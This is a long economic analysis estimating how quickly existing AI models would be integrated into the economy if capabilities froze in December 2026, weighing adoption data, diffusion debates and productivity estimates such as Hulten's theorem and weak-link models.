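A model that does well on a benchmark may still make a poor product. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. To build a reliable product, developers often need experience from real use, which they can gather only as fast as the risk of mistakes allows. A chess program can become better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to be safe enough to try on the road before it could produce the data for the next. In offices, much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

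Once a product exists, people have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after those models were released.

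That last example also shows how quickly a product change can remove a barrier. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply even though people hadn't learned anything new. Developers could keep making improvements like this under a frontier freeze, so slow learning by users needn't always mean slow integration.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that it takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. He compared it to the electrification of factories, and expects work to have been fundamentally reorganised "a couple of decades from now".

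Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies unusually well to a freeze. They say their timelines are long because of what happens after invention, and would be long even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A freeze would stop invention, but the other three stages would continue. However, the decades they forecast lead to a world with AI "far more advanced than it is today", so they include repeated rounds of invention and adjustment. A single round, with the models of December 2026, should take less time. Electrification, their main historical evidence, took forty years, but only 12 to 26 of those years seem to apply to a freeze.

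### Where the delay is deliberate

Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption in safety-critical work as partly a choice, and often a good one. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, for purposes such as assessing insurance risk or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, although newer ones were available. Simple models are easier to check, and it is hard to predict how a complex one will behave outside testing.

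Their main example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. An insurer testing a model on old claims could make the same mistake if the files included notes written after the decision. This is a good reason to keep the six-month trial on new claims, even though it is one of the longest steps in the project.

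In **medicine**, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises devices, including some diagnostic software, and doctors can be sued for malpractice and must follow professional codes. These rules restrict some uses much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Transcription could spread through hospitals as fast as ordinary office software, while a system that made diagnoses on its own would need approval and somebody to accept liability.

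Radiology shows that AI's capabilities can be a poor guide to future employment. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that the profession is now projected to grow for decades, and the reason is apparently not that radiologists still beat AI at some identified skill.

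**Law** also has some tasks that are easier to hand to AI than others. AI can summarise, translate and search documents while a lawyer remains responsible for the result. Legal argument is harder to hand over, because courts generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people, and the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents. Even permitted uses may raise productivity less than they appear to. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, each side has more to read, and the productivity gain could be close to zero.

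**Banking and insurance** rules can differ from task to task. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, which carry strict requirements. It doesn't list the settlement of car claims. The insurer could reduce its legal risk further by letting the model approve small claims but never refuse one, because a customer whose claim is wrongly refused may sue. A wrong approval would cost the insurer at most $2,000.

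Outside such fields, legal limits may matter much less. In the 2021 survey, only 1 percent of factories named uncertainty about regulation as a barrier to AI, while 43 percent named cost and 28 percent said they had no use for it.

A rule that blocks some work but eventually changes can delay full integration, because that work still counts towards the ceiling. A permanent ban needn't delay it, since the ban takes the work out of the ceiling altogether. On the invented curve used earlier, the economy reaches 90 percent in year 15. If legal restrictions made a fifth of the worthwhile work start ten years late, the economy would reach 90 percent in about year 20. If only a tenth started late, it would get there in year 17 or 18.

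Ten years may be too short for some institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. Such a system stays in place by default until enough organisations agree on a replacement.

### Whether AI is a normal case

Critics reply that slow diffusion in the past doesn't show that AI will spread slowly, because earlier technologies couldn't think. A steam engine couldn't design a better steam engine or work out where to use one. The writer Scott Alexander made a similar case in "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", where a central point of disagreement is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. "AI is Not Normal Technology", a 2026 essay that overlaps heavily with Alexander's, emphasises the enormous changes that superintelligent AI might bring.

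Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them. They briefly reply that the obstacles lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A more intelligent model would still need a hospital's records, a regulator's approval and a patient's consent. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

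Most of this dispute doesn't apply if AI stops improving. Frozen models can't become superintelligent or build better successors, which rules out the development that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. The part of the objection that still applies concerns existing models. These reach users almost instantly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because access is just one of many steps. Unlike an electric motor, though, the models can also do some of the work needed to fit them into a business.

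## Testing the reasons for faster integration

People who expect AI to integrate faster than electricity or computers did usually give one of four reasons. Language models reach customers over existing networks and take instructions in plain language. They can also do some of the integration work themselves. If an AI could fill a whole job, a firm could add it with little reorganisation, as it would a new employee. Finally, AI companies now send engineers to help their customers, and new firms can start without old systems.

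A reason for faster integration justifies shortening the estimates for a freeze only if it doesn't depend on models getting better and the estimates don't already include it. The adoption curves, for example, use data on how fast AI has spread, so they already reflect how easy AI is to get.

### How AI compares with computers and the internet

Esposito and Zhang compare technologies at the same age, counted from the first usable product. For generative AI, they start with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from February 2019 that few people used at work. The table also shows ages counted from the product that became the mass standard, which was the 1981 IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI.

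| Technology and date | Workers using it at work | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, spring 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

By the first count, AI spread at work about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as computers. By the second, it took about a third as long as computers did. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives the same figure.

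The tracker publishes results from the same worker survey that supplied the data for the adoption curves. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, down from 45.2 percent in the spring. The share of working hours in which they used it fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. It had been 5.7 percent in August 2025, even though fewer workers used AI then.

The curve for hours depends heavily on one quarter's figures, which may be a fluke. If the data ended in August instead of May, the curve would reach 90 percent of the low ceiling in late 2039 instead of 2032, and 90 percent of the high ceiling in 2053 instead of 2039.

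Computer records also suggest light use. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) cites figures from ActivTrak, which makes software for monitoring employees' computers. Among AI users at 1,111 organisations, 57 percent spent less than 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools. These records may miss AI built into other programs. Still, the evidence is consistent with people being able to try AI almost at once but not yet using it for much of their work.

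### Whether use is evening out across American states

In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated in its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, that use per person could become equal across American states within two to five years. That would be about ten times faster than important technologies spread in the twentieth century.

The index divides each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A state with a score of 2 uses Claude twice as much as its population would suggest. If use per person were equal everywhere, every state would score 1. Anthropic assumed that scores move towards 1 according to the formula

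score next quarter = (score this quarter)^β.

A lower β means faster movement. If β is 0.77, a state that starts at 2 falls to 1.71 after three months and 1.51 after six. Closing 90 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms, takes ln 0.1 ÷ ln β quarters.

| Basis for β | β | Years to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark for twentieth-century technologies | 0.99 | 57 |
| Simple comparison of August and November 2025 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
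| Same comparison, corrected for sampling noise | 0.89 | 4.9 |

The correction matters because the scores come from samples of conversations. If a state's August sample happened to contain unusually many conversations, its score would probably fall in November even if nobody had changed their habits. To correct for this, Anthropic predicted each state's August score from its mix of occupations. The corrected β is barely distinguishable from 1, the value that would mean no convergence.

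In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) added data from February and raised the estimate to five to nine years. Differences between countries had grown slightly.

Even nine years would be fast, but equal use across states is a poor measure of integration. Every state could score 1 while using AI for only 6 percent of its work. The historical benchmark of roughly fifty years is also for the spread of hiring for jobs connected with new technologies, not their use. And states may never become equal, because the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences in use between them.

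### McAfee's case and Hanson's reply

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, made the best-known case for fast diffusion while he was a visiting fellow at Google. He argued that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy, but that generative AI would do so faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language (McAfee, 2024, *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI*).

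A draft of McAfee's full report, *Generally Faster* (2024), adds that modern software comes in modules with standard connections, so firms can combine AI with other programs much more easily than they once could. McAfee also points to quick gains in call centres, where workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour and the benefits began to appear within a month.

Robin Hanson replies in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias) that being online and understanding language are a small part of what it takes to add economic value, and that many firms have found the rest hard. He compares the AI boom to the late 1990s, when enthusiasts said the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete. In his view, the economists who expected the change to take much longer were basically right.

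McAfee and Hanson disagree less than they seem to. McAfee expects transformative effects to *begin* this decade, and says the largest gains will come when people redesign processes and whole organisations. He expects this to be quick by historical standards but doesn't say how quick. Hanson is talking about effects large enough to show up in economic growth or the share of people who work. If AI began to transform some industries in 2029 and visibly raised national growth in the 2040s, both could claim to have been right.

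Easy access alone produced gains in the call centre because each worker could use the assistant's suggestions in the next conversation without anyone else having to change anything. It would help much less with an insurance claim, which passes through several departments.

Inexperience with chatbots doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In the March index, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 points more often when doing similar tasks. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have quit before six months. But if practice helps this little, most of the delay probably has other causes, as Hanson says.

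Networks and plain language would still help AI spread after a freeze. McAfee also expected AI to spread fast because each improvement would reach users everywhere on release, and that reason would no longer apply. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, likewise think rapid improvement has probably reinforced fast adoption.

The lower bound of 12 years in the electricity comparison already leaves out the years that factories spent waiting for cheap electric power, because of the freeze. Easy access is also a good reason to leave those years out, but they can't be subtracted twice. Easy access might shorten the remaining 12 years a little, since factories were still buying motors and wiring buildings in the 1920s.

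### Agents that do the integration work

A software agent can write the program that connects two databases, look for customer records that contradict each other, and turn old manuals into a description of how a department works. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might therefore speed up its own diffusion by doing what skilled workers did when earlier technologies arrived. This argument still applies if AI stops improving, because the models of December 2026 can already do much of this work.

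In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that those employees' output rose as they adopted new tools.

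The limit was human attention. Even outside technical jobs, Anthropic's employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they built tools to keep track of the agents, which is a new kind of work. Anthropic also sells these agents, and its employees are unusually skilled at using them, so an ordinary insurer should expect less from the same models.

Agents that connected the records and ran the test instantly would shorten the insurer's 32-month claims project by five months, while agents that only halved the time for both steps would shorten it by four and a half. Much better agents would therefore save only another two weeks, so a freeze would barely delay the project.

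Agents could save more time by letting the insurer redesign more processes at once. The table compares 32-month and 27.5-month projects for the insurer's 40 processes, assuming that later projects can't reuse earlier work.

| | 5 projects at a time | 10 projects at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No help from agents | 21 years | 11 years |
| Agents halve the work on records and testing | 18 years | 9 years |

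Agents would cut the insurer's time from 21 years to 9 only if a shortage of data staff were limiting it to five projects. If its managers and lawyers were already fully occupied, agents would cut the time only to 18 years.

Much of the remaining work is hard to delegate to AI. An agent can draft a rule that lets the model pay claims under $2,000, but somebody with authority has to adopt it. The claims, legal and finance departments have to agree on which gives up staff and which takes on new duties. When the model pays a fraudulent claim, a person has to answer for it. In a Gallup survey that Exame cites, 52 percent of frequent AI users said they spent less time gathering information, but 83 percent said their time in meetings hadn't changed. In a survey linked to the June index, Anthropic (2026) found that many Claude users, especially experienced ones, named judgment and management as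 things AI lacks.

Some of the information that agents need isn't in any file. Appel and colleagues suggest that firms may have to do costly work to modernise their data before AI can handle complex tasks. Although an agent can reconcile two versions of a customer's address, somebody has to tell it why a supervisor always sends back one repairer's invoices.

Firms may also misjudge how much time agents save. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people may still be just as bad at estimating their own speed.

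### An AI that fills a whole job

When an insurer hires a claims clerk, it provides a desk, a login and some training, but it doesn't redesign the department. If an AI could do everything a clerk does, including learning the local rules and asking colleagues for help, the insurer could add it in much the same way, and integration might take weeks.

An AI that does only part of a job is much harder to fit in than one that does all of it. For the clerk described earlier, AI was worth using for 46 percent of the work. If AI took over that share of the work of ten such clerks, it would free as much time as 4.6 full-time jobs, but that time would be scattered across ten people's days. To benefit, the insurer would have to combine the remaining work into fewer jobs or find the clerks something else to do. An AI that did the whole job could replace the next clerk who left.

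The speed of diffusion is one of three central disagreements about advanced AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised. The other two are whether current methods can reach human-level AI and how fast AI would improve after that. People who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect obstacles outside the AI to slow adoption, however capable the AI is.

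Sarma and colleagues cite Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" in support of rapid diffusion. The model's inputs include how easily AI can substitute for human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient. In the model, when AI takes over some research tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI, which takes over more tasks. Under many sets of assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years. Sarma and colleagues argue that partly automating mental work would similarly speed up later adoption.

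A freeze would break this loop, because AI research would no longer produce better models. A weaker loop would remain, in which agents make AI cheaper to install and so bring in more users. But it wouldn't help with tasks agents can't do. Sarma and colleagues say we may not know how fast AI can diffuse until there are systems far more capable than today's. After a freeze, those systems would never be built, so the strongest version of the whole-job argument would go untested.

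The frozen models don't meet the argument's main condition. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met its standard for an employee, and models still don't learn a job over months. They can replace a worker entirely when the customer buys a finished product, as Gwern did with his decorative letters. But on the invented curve used earlier, even switching a quarter of all worthwhile work to AI at once shortened integration by only about a year.

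In a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson bets that if AI suddenly became far better at mathematics and coding, it would still take decades to spread through most of the economy, because it couldn't learn most other work much faster than before. Many AI researchers reject the view of intelligence behind this bet, but his conclusion is easier to accept if AI stops improving, since the models couldn't learn other jobs through further training.

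### Embedded engineers and new firms

The Mint column on Ode, Anthropic's joint venture for placing engineers with customers, says that spending on model training puts pressure on AI companies to show more revenue. It also predicts that competition will spread the engineers' work, because if a few banks get much better chatbots, the others will have to follow.

A freeze might strengthen this effort, because companies that couldn't sell a better model would have to compete on service. It could also weaken it if investors withdrew their money. Either way, AI companies can't send an engineer to every firm. Suppose they employed 1,000 engineers in teams of five, and each team spent a year with one client. They would reach 200 firms a year, so 10,000 large firms would take 50 years. If each project produced software and procedures that 20 similar firms could use, it would take two and a half years.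 These numbers are invented, but they show that embedded engineers matter mainly if their work can be turned into products for other firms.

The column also warns that replacing existing jobs is the quickest way for a firm to earn money from AI, while redesigning work around employees takes longer. Engineers under pressure to raise revenue may therefore skip this redesign, although it is the more valuable part of integration.

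Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies of whether AI has encouraged people to start new firms. One found that firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding a business. The other found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries more exposed to AI. But the new firms tend to be smaller, and through the first quarter of 2026 exposed industries had no more job growth at new workplaces than similar industries did.

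This may only be a delay. AI can help a founder build a working product in days, but the founder still has to find customers, prove the product is reliable and get any necessary approvals. An insurer founded in 2027 could use AI to handle claims from its first day but still need years to win customers from an older rival.

Even if the increase lasted, it would shorten the transition only modestly. If firms that never reorganise have a fifth of all jobs, their share would take 25 years to halve at the computing era's rate of turnover, and 21 years if turnover were 20 percent faster.

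### How much time each argument could save

| Argument | Does it survive a freeze? | Time it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Easy access | Yes, apart from the boost from better models | Supports 12 years over 17 or 26 in the electricity comparison; nothing off the adoption curves |
| Agents doing integration work | Yes | About 5 months per project; for 40 processes, from 21 years to 18, or to 9 if data staff are the bottleneck |
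| AI filling whole jobs | Only for a minority of work | About a year |
| Embedded engineers | Yes, if AI companies can still pay for them | Unknown; large only where many firms can reuse the work |
| New firms | Yes | About 4 years out of 25 where a fifth of jobs are in firms that never reorganise |

The clearest saving in the adoption-curve dates comes from the three years added for redesigning each process, which agents might cut to about two and a half. That would save about half a year, far less than the seven to fourteen years the August survey would add to those dates.

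The savings also overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. An embedded engineer and a coding agent would both spend much of their time connecting the insurer's records, and the insurer needs them connected only once.

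## Turning adoption into growth and checking published figures

This report counts integration as complete when 90 percent of the long-run productivity gain has arrived. Several economists have estimated how large the gain from AI could be, usually as extra growth per year. To get a yearly figure, they had to assume how long adoption would take, so these figures aren't independent evidence about timing.

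### From one task to the whole economy

If AI halved the cost of writing letters, the economy would not become twice as productive, because letters are a small part of what people do. Economists estimate the overall effect with *Hulten's theorem*:

total gain ≈ Σ (task's share of all costs × proportional saving on the task).

The figures in this example are invented:

| Task | Share of all costs | Saving | Contribution |
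|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and reports | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Checking forms | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole economy | 100% | | 3.5% |

The economy could produce what it does now with 3.5 percent less labour and capital, or about 3.6 percent more with the same amount. Large savings on rare tasks hardly matter, since a 90 percent saving on a task that makes up 0.1 percent of costs would add only 0.09 percent to output.

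The theorem assumes competitive markets and is accurate only for small cost savings. When the cost of a task falls to a fifth, the result depends on whether firms do more of the task and whether the extra work is useful to them.

### Anthropic's calculation with fixed models

The published calculation closest to a freeze is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, November 2025). It calculates what existing models would add to American productivity if neither the models nor people's skill in using them improved for ten years. The study used Claude to estimate, for 100,000 Claude conversations, how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent.

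Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET. They weighted each task by the time workers spend on it, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. They assumed that AI saved no time on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. This gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which would double the rate since 2019. They multiplied this by labour's share of income, about 0.6, to get 1.1 points for total factor productivity.

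The ten years is an assumption. Tamkin and McCrory calculated the total gain from universal adoption and spread it over a decade. The total is about 18 *log points*, or hundredths of a natural logarithm, which works out at a 20 percent rise in output per hour. The same total gives very different growth rates over other periods:

| Years to universal adoption | Extra growth per year (percentage points) |
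|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.6 |

Output per hour ends up equally high in all three cases, so the 1.8 figure is not evidence that integration takes ten years. The gain would also probably not arrive evenly. On the invented curve used earlier, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth in year 3, 1.6 in year 9 and 0.6 in year 15. After that the boost to growth would fade, but output would stay higher.

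The total depends heavily on the 80 percent saving, which is probably too high because Claude had no record of any time people spent checking or correcting its work after the conversation ended. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations, and it ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.50). But they did not test its estimates of how much time AI saves.

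Other evidence suggests smaller time savings. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments, reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. A 30 percent productivity gain means 23 percent less time per task. In the worker survey used for the adoption curves, workers reported saving about 21 minutes for each hour of AI use, so a job that would have taken 81 minutes took 60, a similar saving of 26 percent. Using 26 percent instead of 80 percent would reduce Tamkin and McCrory's total from 18 log points to between 3 and 4.

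In January 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for its chat product and 1.0 for requests that customers' software sent directly to the model. It multiplied the time savings on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded. By Claude's assessment, the overall success rate was 67 percent in chat and 49 percent for direct requests. Newer models have since overtaken those in the study, so the success rates would probably be higher for a freeze in December 2026.

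In the same report, Anthropic used a new sample of a million conversations and counted savings only on tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Anthropic chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given roughly 5 points a year. Some of those rare tasks may be good uses that few people have discovered, while others may be experiments that nobody will repeat. The estimate therefore depends on the ceiling on adoption, which can't be measured from a sample of current use.

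### Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is far smaller. He found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, later adapted his method. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, sets out the formula:

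long-run gain = exposed share × share worth automating × labour saving × labour's share of costs.

Acemoglu's figures are roughly 20% × 23% × 25% × 57%, or 0.7 percent. Arnon's starting figures, with labour at 60 percent of costs, give 40% × 23% × 25% × 60%, or 1.4 percent.

The difference in exposure comes mostly from how the two economists read the same data. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do, and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle group, scored 0.5, contained tasks that were 50 to 90 percent automatable. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of each task, which fell short of his threshold, so he left the group out. Arnon used the original definition and counted those tasks at 70 percent. He also gave more weight to the next group up. Arnon's reading seems better, since the scores were only a convenient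 scale.

Both economists took the 23 percent from the computer vision study, and that figure is probably too low for language models. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of the economy, yet in August 2026 workers were already using it in 5.3 percent of their hours. Some of those uses may not be worth the cost. But workers reported in the spring that AI saved them 2.2 percent of all working hours. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, total factor productivity would already be about 1.3 percent higher, nearly double the gain Acemoglu predicted for the whole decade. His estimate now looks low, though workers may have overestimated the savings or used the time to take breaks.

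He has a better argument about the saving per task. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that he separates easy-to-learn tasks, which have objectively correct results, from hard ones that need judgment about the context. More than 70 percent of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so the average saving in those experiments may be too high for much professional work.

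In Arnon's projection, firms fit AI almost fully into production within about 15 years, by around 2040, and a little further adoption follows. He based this path on the combined adoption curves for personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, extended to 35 years after a product reaches the mass market. His output estimates seem to imply a much longer transition because the gains keep growing after 2040. He estimates that AI will make output 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

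So most of the gains after 2040 come from better technology and a changing economy, not from slow adoption. Arnon assumes that the labour saving will rise from 25 to 40 percent as AI improves and that the affected share of the economy will grow from just under 10 percent to about 15 percent. With those later values, the formula gives 3.6 percent instead of 1.4, so more than half of his long-run gain depends on these two changes. If the labour saving stayed at today's 25 percent, his method would give a much smaller gain, most of it by about 2040.

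The table makes the three estimates comparable. The share of work for Anthropic's study is the share that would produce 18 log points if AI saved 80 percent of the time on every affected task, a figure that does not appear in the study.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 9%, rising to 15% | About 11% |
| Labour saving on that work | About 25% | 25%, rising to 40% | 80% |
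| Adoption | Within 10 years | Mostly by 2040 | Complete in 10 years |
| Gain in total factor productivity | About 0.7% in 10 years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | About 11% in 10 years |

Tamkin and McCrory estimate a gain about 16 times as large as Acemoglu's, although both estimates cover ten years. None of the difference comes from the speed of adoption. Tamkin and McCrory count about 2.4 times as much work and a saving on that work 3.2 times as large. They also use the logarithm of the speed-up instead of the proportional saving, which accounts for another factor of two. For a task that becomes five times faster, the logarithm is 1.61 and the proportional saving is 0.8.

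Even Acemoglu's own approach can produce a very different estimate when a few inputs change. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure.

In its 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI*, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that half of the work activities people then did could be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. That was about a decade earlier than its previous estimate. These dates included time for the technology to improve and for firms to adopt it, so 2045 is not an estimate of how long it would take to integrate existing models. If AI stopped improving, some of those activities would never become automatable, and firms could start automating the others at once. McKinsey's growth figures were much higher than Acemoglu's. *Economic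 Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) groups McKinsey's figures with a forecast of about 1.5 points a year in labour productivity.

### When the slowest step sets the limit

The estimates so far add up savings task by task, but tasks often depend on one another. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work, including six hours of paperwork and four hours of visits and phone calls. If AI makes the paperwork five times faster, the claim still takes 5.2 hours. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of a process *k* times faster, total time falls only to

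1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*.

Each claim then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.52 times as much staff time as before, so the same staff can handle 1.9 times as many claims. Even if the paperwork took no time, they could handle only 2.5 times as many. The logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem gives 2.6 times, which is impossible unless extra paperwork can replace some of the visits.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls the slow steps *weak links*. His standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, no matter how good its other parts were. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, describes his evidence from computing. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of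 the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 1, people buy just enough more of a cheaper task to keep its share of spending the same, and the logarithmic formula is correct. When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from those it does. Anthropic's January report tried a σ of 0.5, which reduces its method to the formula for the insurance claim. Its estimate of extra growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9, or between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for failed tasks.

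Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines do a set of tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all paid labour, which makes up a third of the economy. This would raise output by 50 percent if σ were 0.5, but by only 18 or 19 percent if it were 0.3, the value they prefer.

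These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged, which in effect assumes that the people AI frees do no other work. If that third of the economy's resources could move to the remaining tasks and be as productive there, output would rise by at least half, whatever the value of σ. A freed claims clerk can take on more phone calls fairly soon, but needs years of training to become a nurse or an electrician.

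### Whether weak links mean a longer wait

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In a talk in May, Jones compared this delay to that of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since an early milestone in 2005. But Jones assumes that AI will keep improving and eventually take over most of the remaining steps. If AI stopped improving, the steps that frozen models can't do would stay slow. Weak links would then mainly reduce the final gain, and full integration would not have to wait for a breakthrough.

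The claim formula can also estimate the final gain. The table applies it to the low and high ceilings from earlier, using the 26 percent saving from the worker survey and Claude's estimate of 80 percent.

| Rise in output per hour | AI saves 26% of time | AI saves 80% of time |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling (15% of work) | 4% | 14% |
| High ceiling (50% of work) | 15% | 67% |

Weak links delay the gain slightly, because speeding up one step is worth more once the others are fast. In the most extreme case in the table, the economy must make about 94 percent of the worthwhile changes before it gets 90 percent of the gain. On the invented curve, that delays the finish from year 15 to between years 16 and 17. In the other three cases, the delay is less than half a year.

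Moving people into different jobs could take longer. If much of the gain depended on clerks retraining for work that AI can't do, or on young people choosing different careers, productivity might still be rising well after firms had finished installing AI. None of the adoption curves includes this time.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much American productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over any new tasks. They found that at least 87 percent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. A capability freeze is nearly the reverse, since the models stay the same while people apply them to more work. The result suggests that spreading machines to new tasks mattered more than improving them at old ones, which is encouraging for growth during a freeze. But machines often had to improve before they could take on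 a new task, and frozen models couldn't improve. The 87 percent figure also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly each industry automated, and it falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

### The gain from reorganising

Adding up savings on existing tasks can miss most of a new technology's eventual effect. When factories switched to electric drive, the fuel they saved was worth at most 25% × 3%, or about 0.75%, of their costs by Hulten's formula. Yet factories often produced 20% or 30% more once they could rearrange their machines.

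Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that the largest gains from earlier technologies came from reorganising production, and that their method can't predict how firms will reorganise or how quickly. An insurer that redesigned its claims process, for instance, might start selling cheap policies that used to cost too much to administer.

If AI follows the same pattern, the task-based estimates are too low, and the gains they omit, from reorganising work, would come last. Suppose faster work on existing tasks raises output by 5 percent and reorganisation eventually adds another 10. Even after firms had made every task-level saving, the economy would have only a third of its long-run gain. The date of full integration would then depend mainly on how long firms took to redesign their work, which none of these growth estimates measures.

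## A worked estimate and how it compares with forecasts

An estimate of when integration would finish has to combine the spread of AI use with the time firms need to redesign their work. The calculation below assumes a model freeze, under which firms can still fine-tune existing models and build tools around them. A model freeze rules out the new, cheaper models that would raise the ceiling under a frontier freeze, so treating the ceiling as fixed is reasonable.

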